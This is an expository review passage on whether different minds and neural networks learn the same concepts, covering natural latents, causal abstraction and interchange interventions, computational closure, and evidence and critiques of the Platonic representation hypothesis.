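Eisenstat's motives differ from Wentworth's. He considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests that the world has one correct set of abstractions. He would prefer to explain only why people's concepts agree. Demski points out that Eisenstat's mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, since it also gives conditions under which there is a single correct set of latents.

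### Concepts that don't fit

Some useful concepts seem to have no lasting physical effects that these theories could capture. One of Wentworth's readers gave the example of a sheet of paper with writing on it. A summary of the information that matters far away could easily include that the paper weighs 72 grams and has slightly more ink in the top right corner, but it would be harder to include whether the writing is "surreal", "humorous" or "accurate".

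"Accurate" is the hardest case. Suppose the document describes an ancient event and no other evidence of it survives. Even an excellent historian couldn't make anything in the future depend on whether the document is accurate, but could easily count its letters and act on the result. Yet people understand what it would mean for the document to be accurate, and hardly anyone cares how many letters it has.

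Wentworth agreed that chaos in physical systems doesn't produce all human abstractions. He still thinks the more general idea, a summary of what is relevant "far away", covers them if we interpret distance broadly enough. On his account, "accurate" describes how well somebody's model matches what it models, so we need to consider models of other models as well as physical objects. This may be right, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test. If we can choose a new meaning of "far away" for each difficult concept, almost any concept will count as natural. To avoid this, Wentworth would need to say in advance which kinds of distance he allows.

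A concept can also be useful for reasons that have little to do with summarising what things share. Many different sounds count as the word "stop", but another reader pointed out that the word is useful because people react to it. The same reader noted that because a gear's parts move together, we can predict how the whole gear will move from one part, and we can turn the whole gear by pushing one tooth. Even so, a theory about prediction alone doesn't explain what an agent can do with a concept.

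*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* argues that natural latents are only a small part of the concepts that people find easy to use. A toddler quickly learns "ball", and adults have no difficulty seeing an orange as both a fruit and a kind of ball. But shoes and stones also fly through the air in one piece, so that fact may belong to the concept "object" rather than "ball". We don't know how far the world determines which facts go with which concept, and how far each mind arranges them in its own way.

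The essay also predicts that every natural latent will be intuitive, which seems too strong. The million random digits in Alice's two identical files were an exact natural latent, but nobody would find them easy to think about. Wentworth and Lorell regard natural latents as basic components that they hope to combine into structures rich enough to represent everyday concepts.

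## A program on a computer: summaries that get part of the mechanism right

A program describes what a chip does almost perfectly, unless the supply voltage drifts or something corrupts the memory. Suppose a program adds three digits, x, y and z, by computing S = x + y and then S + z. Given 1, 2 and 3, it gets 3 and then 6. Someone who knows the digits and the program can predict the answer as well as someone who has measured every voltage in the chip, even if the chip contains billions of transistors.

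A printed table of the answers to all 1,000 possible inputs would predict equally well. Its predictions differ from the program's only when something disturbs the chip. Suppose a cosmic ray hits the memory that holds S and flips one bit, turning 3 (0011 in binary) into 11 (1011). Someone using the table still expects 6, but someone who knows the program and hears about the flipped bit expects the chip to add 3 to 11 and answer 14, which it does. The program makes this prediction possible because it describes the steps between input and output, while the table lists only the output for each input.

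The program is also a partial abstraction, because it describes the mechanism correctly only while the hardware stays within certain limits. If the voltage drops so far that the adding circuit misses some carries, the chip no longer adds correctly, and tracing the program gives the wrong answer. The same can happen if the cosmic ray hits the stored instructions instead of the data.

### Causal abstraction

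Natural latents don't distinguish the program from the table, because their definition concerns what one part of a system reveals about another, not what happens when somebody changes a part. The theory of causal abstraction covers such changes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general version of the theory for researchers who study neural networks.

There are two ways to work out what a change to the chip will do to the program's variables. We can change the voltages, let the chip run, and then translate the resulting voltages into the program's terms. Or we can translate the change first, make it in the program, and run the program. The program is a causal abstraction of the chip if both routes always give the same result:

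τ(L<sub>i</sub>) = H<sub>ω(i)</sub>

Here L<sub>i</sub> is the state of the low-level system after a change i, τ is the summary, ω(i) is the corresponding change to the high-level model, and H<sub>ω(i)</sub> is the state of that model after ω(i).

In the standard version, we sort the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus a group that we ignore. Geiger and colleagues show that every summary of this kind combines three operations. We can drop variables, such as the speed of the cooling fan. We can merge values, as when we count every voltage above half a volt as 1. And we can merge variables, as when we read four bits as a single number.

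Some changes to the chip have no counterpart in the program. Lowering a cell from 0.9 to 0.8 volts changes nothing in the program, and lowering it to 0.1 volts turns a 1 into a 0, but a cell stuck at exactly half a volt corresponds to neither value. The definition requires the two routes to agree only for changes we can translate, so a program can satisfy it perfectly and still not help an engineer deal with a faulty power supply.

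### An adder worked by hand

Suppose a researcher has an adding machine but doesn't know how it works. She guesses that it calculates S = x + y and then adds z, and she wants to find where it keeps S. She runs it on one input, called the base, but replaces the contents of one memory cell with what that cell held when the machine ran on another input, called the source. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) calls this an interchange intervention and illustrates it with the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 6. If the cell holds S, the answer should change from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

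Suppose this machine stores x + y as two decimal digits in separate cells, one for tens and one for units, and the researcher has found only the units cell. With the base 1, 2, 3, the tens cell holds 0 throughout:

| Source | x + y in the source | Units cell after the swap | Machine's answer | Answer she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6 | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| 0, 8, 1 | 8 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 7, 8, 6 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
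| 5, 5, 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 | 13 |

The swap works if x + y is below 10 in both inputs, or at least 10 in both. Otherwise the answer is wrong by 10. Of the 100 possible pairs of x and y, 45 add up to 10 or more, so for random digits the swap works with probability 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5 percent. Swapping both cells always works. The machine adds correctly, so she couldn't have found the mistake by giving it ordinary sums.

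A coincidence could also mislead the researcher. Suppose another machine adds y and z first, and then x. If she runs it on the base input 1, 2, 3 but replaces the value in its intermediate cell with the one from the source input 4, 5, 6, it outputs 1 + 11 = 12. This is the answer she expects, although the machine never calculates x + y. The source 4, 5, 7 reveals the mistake, because the machine then outputs 13 instead of 12. For random digits, the output would match her prediction 6.7 percent of the time. To establish that her model is a causal abstraction of the machine, she must show that they match for every pair of inputs.

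### Scoring a proposed algorithm

Real networks almost never pass such a strict test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the proposed algorithm predicts. In the adder, the score is 50.5 percent for the units cell and 100 percent for both cells together. If researchers only swapped each input with itself, the score would be the ordinary accuracy of the network's answers.

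In 2021 Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a language task. A network reads two sentences, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct labels come from an algorithm that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. After training, BERT, an early language model, got 88.5 percent of new examples right, while an older type of network got 46 percent.

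To test whether BERT had learned something like the algorithm, they took 1,000 examples that BERT answered correctly and tried the swap on all million ordered pairs. They did this for each phrase in the algorithm and each place where BERT might plausibly store the result, then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap worked. For almost every phrase, they found a substantial set in BERT and a much smaller one in the older network. The algorithm is therefore a partial abstraction of BERT that holds on some inputs.

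They also trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a fact from a network's internal activity. Probes could read how the two object phrases were related from nearly every place they examined, but swaps changed BERT's answer in the right way at only a few of them. In many places, then, the information was present but did not affect the answer from there. Similarly, a technician might work out what a program is doing from the chip's heat, but warming the chip slightly wouldn't change the program's variables.

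The researcher can't tell from an interchange score of 85 percent whether the failures follow a simple pattern or happen at random. Suppose only 8 percent of her test sums have x + y of ten or more. The units cell alone then scores 0.08² + 0.92², or about 85 percent, because the swap fails whenever exactly one of the two inputs needs a tens digit. If she keeps the 92 percent of inputs with sums below ten separate from the rest, her model is exactly right for them.

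The score also depends on how many swaps should change the answer. Suppose the answers are yes or no, and the algorithm predicts that 70 percent of swaps will leave them unchanged. Swapping a part that the network ignores will score 70 percent. A score of 85 percent means that only half of the swaps that should have changed the answer did so, assuming that every swap that should have left it unchanged did. For this reason, Geiger and colleagues required each set of examples to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

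If the researcher's swaps are varied and most of them should change the answer, a score of 85 percent is good evidence that the part she is swapping does roughly the job she thinks it does. But it doesn't mean that the algorithm explains 85 percent of what the network computes.

### Looking for a carry in a language model

Networks often spread a variable over many neurons. Suppose one neuron holds a + b and another holds a − b. If a is 3 and b is 1, they hold 4 and 2. To change a to 5 without changing b, we must set them to 6 and 4. Swapping only the first neuron would give 6 and 2, which means a is 4 and b is 2. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) deals with this using a method called distributed alignment search, which rotates the network's activity into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates, and rotates back.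 The method learns the rotation that makes the swaps work best.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use it on addition. The experiment searched for the carry, the 1 that passes from one column to the next in written addition, in a language model that adds four-digit numbers. Each test paired two sums with different carries into the tens or hundreds column, chosen so that swapping the carries should change exactly one digit of the answer. In two versions of the model, from different stages of training, the search selected layer 7, just before the model computes that column.

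On new problems, the swap produced the exact predicted answer only 1.6 percent of the time in one version and 12.5 percent in the other. The scores were hardly better on the problems used to tune the search, at 3.1 and 9.4 percent, so poor generalisation wasn't the main problem. The model may still use a carry but keep several copies, so that changing one has little effect, or store it in a form that no rotation can isolate. It may also add without using a carry.

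### When any algorithm fits

An obvious response is to allow more complicated translations than rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction at all, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that does the task. Their proof makes some further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is infinite, as it is for sentences.
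- No layer of the network loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some pattern of activity that leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The trick is roughly to use a translation complicated enough to identify the input from a layer's activity, work out what the algorithm would have done after the swap, and pick a pattern of activity that leads to that answer. The translation therefore does the calculation attributed to the network.

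The proof shows only that such a translation exists, so Sutter and colleagues also checked whether a computer could learn one. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks which of the two names appears again and answers with the other. With a flexible translation, they reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on language models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. On a small untrained network with a different task, they reached over 80 percent.

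Sutter and colleagues found that the learned translations failed on names that hadn't appeared in training, so testing on new inputs catches some false matches. The score for one implausible algorithm also stayed near 50 percent, the level of guessing, but they attributed this to a translation that was still too simple.

Restricting the translation to rotations also helps. In a model with 410 million parameters, the score for rotations rose roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible translation scored nearly 100 percent from the start of training. This fits the idea that networks store concepts in a simple linear form, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't justify that conclusion formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may perform some of the computation itself.

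Researchers don't always mention this assumption. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), which also uses rotations, states that a high score "means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented". That inference seems reasonable only if rotations are the right kind of translation.

The natural abstraction hypothesis might eventually explain which translations to allow. Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't do so yet, because they start from a given division of the data and don't account for how much work it takes to extract information.

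### Summaries that run by themselves

A program is useful partly because a programmer can run it forward in time without checking the voltages at every step. Not all summaries allow this. Suppose a memory cell has four states: strong 0, weak 0, strong 1 and weak 1. The stored bit groups these into two blocks, one for 0 and one for 1. On each clock tick, the cell moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its current state.

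Such a system is lumpable if all the states in a block have the same total chance of moving to any other given block. If every state has a 1 percent chance of leaving its block, then the bit has a 1 percent chance of flipping on every tick, whether it is weak or strong. Knowing the strength never improves a forecast of the bit, so we can simulate the bit by itself. An old record of the bit still slowly becomes less useful for predicting it, as happened with the noisy bit in the game of Telephone.

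Now suppose a weak cell has a 2 percent chance of flipping on each tick and a strong one never flips. If the cell is weak half the time, the average chance is still 1 percent. But a cell that has just flipped must have been weak, and if it is still weak, it has a 2 percent chance of flipping back on the next tick, twice the average. The bit's current value is therefore no longer enough to predict it without also knowing the bit's history or the cell's strength.

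How much this matters depends on how quickly strength changes. Suppose the cell has a 25 percent chance on each tick of changing from weak to strong or back, and that flipping the bit leaves its strength the same. An engineer inspects the cell once and writes down both the bit and the strength. The difference that strength makes to the chance of a flip then halves with every tick:

| Ticks since the inspection | Chance of a flip on the next tick if the cell was weak | Chance if it was strong | Chance that the recorded bit is still right |
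|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 5 | 1.03% | 0.97% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.001% | 0.999% | 91% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% | 50% |

The last column is an average over cells that started weak and cells that started strong. To predict flips over the next tick or two, the engineer needs to know the strength. After about five ticks, the old strength hardly affects the chance of another flip, so a model of the bit alone works well. After several hundred ticks, the old record of the bit no longer helps with prediction either. The bit is therefore a useful summary only on timescales longer than the few ticks strength takes to settle and shorter than the hundred or so ticks the bit takes, on average, to flip. Energy is a useful summary of a gas over a similarly limited range of timescales.

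Real memory is useful because a cell's strength, or its equivalent, settles extremely quickly, while a bit normally lasts far longer than any calculation. A fault can shrink the enormous window between these two timescales. If a low voltage kept every cell weak, bits would flip twice as often, and the engineer would have to look below the level of bits to find out why.

### Computational closure

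Fernando Rosas and colleagues study summaries like these in *Software in the natural world* (2024). They ask when it makes sense to treat a natural system as software running on hardware, and whether two organisms of the same species could be running the same software. They use three conditions, which *Emergence* (2025), a review of the wider subject, explains informally:

- Informational closure: an observer who knows the large-scale state can't predict its future any better by looking at the small-scale details.
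- Causal closure: someone can control the system at the large scale without knowing those details, as a programmer does by editing code.
- Computational closure: this compares the simplest machines that predict each level as well as possible. To build such a machine, we use Crutchfield's procedure of grouping histories by the forecasts they lead to. A summary is computationally closed if its machine is a coarse-graining of the machine for the full system.

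The memory cell with a 1 percent chance of flipping in every state is informationally closed. The cell with a 2 percent chance in some states and 0 percent in others isn't, though it comes close over longer times.

Rosas and colleagues showed that informational and causal closure are equivalent, and that both are stricter than computational closure. For example, suppose a game gets its random numbers from a long file of recorded coin tosses. A player who sees only the tosses used so far can do no better than treat the next one as a fair toss, so the player's best predictive machine has just one state. A one-state machine is a coarse-graining of any other machine, so the tosses are computationally closed. They aren't informationally closed, because somebody who opens the file can read what comes next.

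Rosas and colleagues regard causal closure as certainly necessary for software, and explore what follows if it is also sufficient. It may not be sufficient. The description "this is a memory cell" never changes, so it always predicts itself, but it leaves out the bit stored in the cell, which is what a programmer cares about. Besides checking that a summary can predict itself without information from lower levels, we have to ask how much of the system's behaviour it covers, just as we asked how much information the dog's sex left unexplained on the two vets' cards.

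### Why engineers draw boxes and lines

The adder's program can be drawn as a small diagram, with lines from x and y into a box marked "add", and lines from that box and from z into a second "add" box. Mathematicians call diagrams like this string diagrams. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell's annual account of how they hope to make AI safe, lists string diagrams among the main open problems for their research. They say that nearly every technical diagram is a string diagram, from electronic circuits to charts of software dependencies. They want to know whether string diagrams are a fully general format for high-level descriptions and, if so, whether they can prove it.

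The question matters because a natural latent is only part of a program. It can suggest which quantities, such as S, belong in a high-level description, but it reveals little about how to represent them or what rules connect them. Similarly, knowing that pressure, volume and temperature matter in a gas doesn't give us the gas law. Wentworth and Lorell also don't know how to get efficiently from a high-level description back to low-level details. For example, given the temperature of a gas, they would like to generate a realistic arrangement of the molecules in one small region without simulating the rest. But they would first need a realistic arrangement at the region's edge, which is just as hard to produce.

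One reader of the plan thought that string diagrams are common because they are the simplest way to show both how information travels through time and which things don't affect each other. Another suggested that the explanation lies in human psychology, and that diagrams are everywhere in textbooks because authors leave out whatever doesn't fit into one. For example, methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C because of a vast number of small interactions between molecules. Nobody could follow a diagram of those interactions, so textbooks instead show a diagram of the computer program that simulates the molecules, which people can understand.

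This is a serious alternative, because it would mean that the format results from the limits of human memory. A mind that could track thousands of interactions at once might describe methanol completely differently. A third reader thought that rough explanations could still explain a lot, perhaps even why the freezing point is −98°C and not −108°C. If so, the limit is on how precise a simple diagram can be, and methanol has a partial abstraction like everything else.

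One reader made the more general criticism that Wentworth and Lorell theorise from too few examples, and compared them to the philosophers whom Francis Bacon accused of jumping from a handful of observations to the most general principles. The reader thought they use natural latents for importantly different things, such as one particular rigid object and the whole category "tree". The reader had tried classifying the meanings of words and found even that too abstract, and recommended studying individual words in detail before building up gradually. Another reader agreed, and compared looking for a formula for good concepts to looking for one for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas.

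Wentworth and Lorell give a partial answer in the plan itself. They argue that if abstractions are natural, they can test their mathematics on any number of ordinary physical systems, and that trial and error usually works well in engineering only after a theory has narrowed down what to try. The first critic had some sympathy for this approach and ranked Wentworth's thinking about alignment above that of most academic philosophers, but doubted that natural latents were much progress towards understanding human concepts.

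The criticism seems fair for everyday words, where Wentworth and Lorell have worked through only a few cases. Computers would be a good place to look for more cases, because engineers already know which high-level description is correct. Researchers could measure only the voltages in a simple chip, calculate the natural latents, and check whether these match the program's variables. They could then change those variables and see whether the chip responds as expected from the program.

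## Trained neural networks: whether different models learn the same concepts

Neural networks provide the most direct test of convergence so far, because researchers can train many different ones, give them the same inputs and compare their internal activity.

Two copies of one network trained on the same pictures would probably agree whether or not natural abstractions exist. Agreement is better evidence for the hypothesis when the models differ in architecture, training data, and type of input, as when one has learned only from pictures and the other only from text. The agreement must also exceed what chance would produce. Two networks with random weights can look surprisingly similar on some measures, and comparing hundreds of parts of one network with hundreds of parts of another will turn up a pair that matches fairly well.

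Most of these models turn each picture or sentence into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each network arranges the numbers in its own way, so researchers compare the relations between embeddings rather than the individual numbers. For example, they check whether the embedding of a beagle is closer to that of a wolf than to that of a kettle in both models.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

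Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, with pictures and text as different shadows of the same world.

Their main measure compares nearest neighbours among 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, it lists the ten other pictures whose embeddings in a vision model are closest. For the picture's caption, it lists the ten other captions whose embeddings in a language model are closest. The score is the average share of the ten picture-caption pairs that appear on both lists. Two models with identical lists would score 1. If their embeddings were unrelated, each item on one list would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of being on the other, so the expected score would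 be about 0.01.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another on photographs of places. The models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar neighbours, while the weaker models' neighbours varied much more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models and found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

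The highest score between vision and language was only about 0.16, so the lists shared an average of 1.6 neighbours out of ten. Although that is about 16 times the chance level, Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is mostly noise or a real difference in how the models represent things. Part of it must come from the captions, since a language model that reads only "a dog" can't group the picture with others taken at dusk. Agreement rose when Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions.

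The training task also mattered. CLIP, a vision model trained on pictures together with their captions, matched the language models better than other vision models did. Training CLIP further to sort pictures into fixed categories reduced the match.

They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument for networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity between two embeddings equals, up to a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the things they stand for:

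PMI(a, b) = log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

On the 200 mornings at the basement window, a wet pavement and an umbrella occurred together 41 percent of the time. If they had been unrelated, the figure would have been 25 percent, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log₂(0.41/0.25), or 0.71 bits. The pavement was wet with no umbrella in sight 9 percent of the time, which gives a PMI of −1.47 bits. The average PMI over all the mornings is the mutual information between pavement and umbrella, 0.32 bits.

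If every event in the world had exactly one picture and one description, and no two events shared either, the probabilities would be the same for pictures as for descriptions, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real captions aren't one-to-one with pictures, so the proof doesn't cover them. But Huh and colleagues found one case, colour, that fits the prediction well. They arranged colours by how often they appear near each other in photographs, and again using language models trained on text. Both arrangements roughly matched the way people perceive colours.

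### Correcting for size and chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examined how much of the convergence was an artefact of measurement. It found that larger networks can score higher on measures of similarity for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

Longer embeddings can make unrelated models look more similar. Besides comparing nearest neighbours, researchers often use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' similarities for all pairs of items at once, so it measures the overall arrangement of the items more than the details of each neighbourhood. If two models' embeddings of n items each consist of d independent random numbers, their CKA should be zero, but its expected value is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, this is 0.16 for embeddings of 200 numbers, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192. The numbers in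 a real embedding vary together, which lowers the CKA expected by chance, but it still rises with length.

The other reason is the number of layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually try every pair and report the best. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 pairs, any of which could match by chance.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer match the pictures. They recalculate the score for each of many shuffles and find the threshold τ that only about 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the original score s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. If the original score came from the highest-scoring pair of layers, they also use the highest-scoring pair in each shuffle.

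They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how well one set of embeddings can be rotated onto the other, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They found the same pattern with models trained on video, although only the larger ones showed a clear rise in neighbour agreement. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are close to which, but not on how far apart they are.

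This substantially narrows the original claim, mainly by removing most of the evidence that the overall arrangements become more alike as models improve. It does not show that the arrangements have nothing in common. Translation between models tests that separately.

### Translating without examples

Anyone who has two models' embeddings of the same 10,000 sentences can learn to convert one model's embeddings into the other's. Learning the conversion is much harder when the models have embedded different sentences, because there are no matching pairs to learn from. This is like matching two unlabelled maps of a country, one of them rotated, using only the distances between towns. It is possible only if the two sets of embeddings form nearly the same pattern.

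Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this for models that embed text. Their method, vec2vec, trains a pair of translators on a million passages for each model, with no passage in common. The training rewards them for meeting three conditions:

- Translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from real ones, according to another network that tries to tell them apart.
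- An embedding translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Translation should preserve the similarities between embeddings.

They then translated embeddings of new passages, and the closest of 8,192 candidates was the right one between 82 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the models. In 6 of the 20 combinations, the models were already so compatible that untranslated embeddings worked about as well, but in the other 14, untranslated embeddings got essentially none right.

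The method was less reliable on text unlike its training data, which came from questions and Wikipedia passages. On medical records, accuracy ranged from 1 to 60 percent for pairs of models built on different underlying networks. For pairs that included CLIP, it ranged from almost zero to 72 percent. Training also sometimes failed, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

A flexible translator might create the match between two models instead of finding it, as might the flexible translations that Sutter and colleagues used to find algorithms in untrained networks. This is harder to do without example translations to copy, and a simpler method makes it less plausible still. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, groups each model's embeddings into clusters, matches the clusters by how similar they are to one another, and then fits a map close to a pure rotation. He reports that this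 works as well as vec2vec or better, with 60,000 embeddings instead of two million. A rotation doesn't change distances, so the two models must already have had much the same geometry.

However, text models are all trained on the same kind of data, so matching pictures with text is a harder test. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) tried this with seven vision models and three language models. The method also matches clusters, then repeatedly pairs individual pictures with captions and improves the rotation. The paper measured the share of captions that were closer to a picture than its true caption was. This share should be 0 for a perfect match and 0.5 for a random one, whatever the size of the embeddings.

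The average was 0.154, which means that about 154 out of 1,000 captions would be ahead of the right one, compared with 500 by chance and fewer than one for a version of CLIP trained on 400 million captioned pictures. The original vec2vec stayed close to chance. The match is coarse but preserves some meaning. With the rotation, Schnaus and colleagues could sort small photographs into ten categories by name with 47.4 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent by guessing.

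Averages like these hide many failed runs. Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *From Pairwise to Collective*, ran essentially the same method on 21 combinations of vision and language models, five times each. In 68 of the 105 runs, the error was above 0.05, their threshold for failure. The method's own measure of success could be high even when the matches were wrong, so someone without captioned pictures to check against might not notice the errors.

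They got much better results by combining the models first. All the vision models had seen the same pictures, so they joined the models' embeddings of each picture into one long list and compressed it. They did the same for the language models, using separate captions, and then looked for a single rotation between the two combined sets. None of the 105 results failed, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.0099, which means that an average of about 10 captions in 1,000 would rank ahead of the right one.

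This is probably the best evidence so far that vision and language models share something beyond a rough outline. It resembles the example of the copied strings, whose average length was a far better guide to the original than any single piece. Each model seems to have its own peculiarities, which partly cancel when we combine several. But the captions and pictures came from two halves of one collection of photographs that people had described, and the task is easier when both sides cover the same subjects in the same proportions. On ten other collections, Yin and colleagues could name the contents of pictures only 19.6 percent of the time on average with the combined models, up from 10.9 percent with separate fits.

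Architecture still affects whether models converge. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) compares systems, built on different vision networks, that learn to predict what will happen in five simulated control tasks. Those built on transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, became more alike during training, while one built on a ResNet, an older design, moved away from them. This fits the more modest view that convergence can fail when the design changes.

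### Whether individual features match

Two networks can have similar overall geometry without containing the same individual concepts, so interpretability researchers have looked for shared concepts directly. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed that the same features, and the same small circuits connecting them, form in different networks. They had found edge and curve detectors in several vision networks, including some trained on photographs of places instead of objects, but they described this evidence as anecdotal.

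Edge detectors are also the easiest case. They are close to the best way to describe a small patch of any picture, so we should expect different networks to learn them. The same networks contain neurons that are much harder to match, such as one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers who report only the neurons that are easy to match will overestimate how much networks share. Later work found "Rosetta neurons", which respond to the same patterns in a range of vision models, but finding some matching neurons doesn't establish what fraction of each network matches.

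Sparse autoencoders were meant to split a network's mixed activity into cleaner features. In 2024 Michael Lan and colleagues paired features from different language models by how strongly their activity correlated on the same text. The paired features were arranged more similarly across models than randomly paired features were, which is evidence that the models share features.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same network can learn different features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of one language model, Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random starting values. The autoencoders had about 131,000 features each and shared only around 30 percent of them. Because the network was the same, the differences came entirely from the method. If two autoencoders trained on different networks shared 25 percent of their features, that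 might indicate close agreement between the networks. A comparison between models is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how well two runs on a single model agree.

The instability is some evidence against the claim that abstractions are discrete. If a network's activity came in clearly separate units, different runs of a sparse autoencoder should usually find the same ones. But the instability could just mean that sparse autoencoders are a poor way to find them.

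### Convergence on the world or on us

All these models learned from material that people made. A critic trained in theoretical physics argued in 2026 that this explains the convergence better than any natural structure in the world does. People photograph what interests them, with cameras designed for the wavelengths human eyes can see. They write about the same things, using categories that suit human needs. A vision model and a language model may therefore represent cars similarly because both have learned how people see and describe cars. The critic adds that the networks share a bias toward simple, smooth solutions, which also makes them converge.

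On this view, the convergence is real and useful but local. Models trained on particle physics, galaxy distributions or protein folding might learn concepts that have no human counterpart. Even combining all these data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people chose what to measure and built the instruments.

The critic also disputes Wentworth's best example, the gas. Ludwig Boltzmann defined a gas's entropy as S = k ln W, where W is the number of detailed states that look the same at a large scale. But positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many detailed states. To get a finite number, a physicist must divide the possibilities into cells, and nothing in classical mechanics determines how to divide them. Without cells, the entropy calculated from the exact probabilities never increases. The critic concludes that even here the abstraction depends on the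 observer's choice.

Part of this objection has a simple answer. Let V be the total volume of possible states that look the same, and let h be the size of a cell. Then W = V/h, and

S = k ln V − k ln h

Halving the size of every cell adds k ln 2 to the entropy of every large-scale state. The differences in entropy between states stay the same, and so does the temperature, which depends on how quickly entropy rises with energy. Physicists who choose different cell sizes will therefore make the same predictions about heat.

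Someone could also track the twentieth decimal place of one molecule's position instead of the energy, but collisions would soon make it useless. Observers don't decide which summaries predict well, even though they can choose which one to use. That seems to be the best reply to the critic, and Wentworth's claim about the gas requires nothing more.

The reply has limits. An observer who lived a billion times faster than we do might have little use for energy. The gas is also an unusually favourable case. Even if physics picks out energy, it may not pick out "car" or "chair", and the critic's explanation is most plausible for concepts like those.

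However, shared data can't fully explain the convergence. The two observers at the basement window had exactly the same data, and one of them still had no concept of rain. Networks that learn similar concepts from similar data must also learn in a way that rules out alternative concepts. The evidence so far therefore supports limited convergence, among networks of related designs that learn about the human world from human records.

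Philosophers have made a similar point about the name. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their observations, but objects to inferring a single underlying reality from this. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) considers the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging to.

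### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most obvious test is to train models on data that people did not select. Researchers could put cameras on robots that wander at random through a town, and give other robots only sonar. If the camera models and sonar models agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with models trained on ordinary photographs, human selection would not be the main cause of the agreement. If they agreed with each other but not with the photograph models, the world would still be making models converge, but on concepts different from ours.

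Schnaus and colleagues cite work that found similar alignment among models of molecules and materials, which is evidence that convergence isn't limited to pictures and text about everyday life. Human choice still plays a part, because scientists decide which molecules to study. Agreement between two models of molecules also doesn't show that either has human concepts. The experiment with simulated control tasks doesn't cleanly exclude human choice either, because it used existing vision networks without training them further.

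Researchers could also change the language without changing the world it describes. They could train a language model on a large body of text in an invented language that has one word for both dogs and kettles, another for both cats and ladders, and so on. The text would still describe what each thing does, so some sentences would mention barking and others boiling. If the model still separated dogs from kettles the way a vision model does, the structure would be coming from the world through these descriptions. If it lumped them together, the usual agreement between language and vision models would depend a lot on human vocabulary.

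Wentworth's proposed simulated worlds would allow the most control, because researchers could give two groups of models different samples of the same world. The shared-data explanation predicts that the models will agree mainly when their data was selected in the same way, whereas the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that they will find the same summaries from any sample varied enough to reveal them.

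The choice of training data matters when comparing networks with people. Unlike people, many image networks rely more on texture than on shape, and may label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. One suggested explanation is that they learned from still pictures, while people and animals have to deal with things that move. If so, networks trained on video should rely more on shape. The networks' design could also be responsible, since many detect small repeating patterns.

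### Similar geometry is not a natural latent

None of the similarity or translation experiments measured whether the models had learned natural latents. Natural latents can be translated between observers, but something translatable isn't necessarily a natural latent. For example, two networks might share an arbitrary code because they had similar designs and the same training data.

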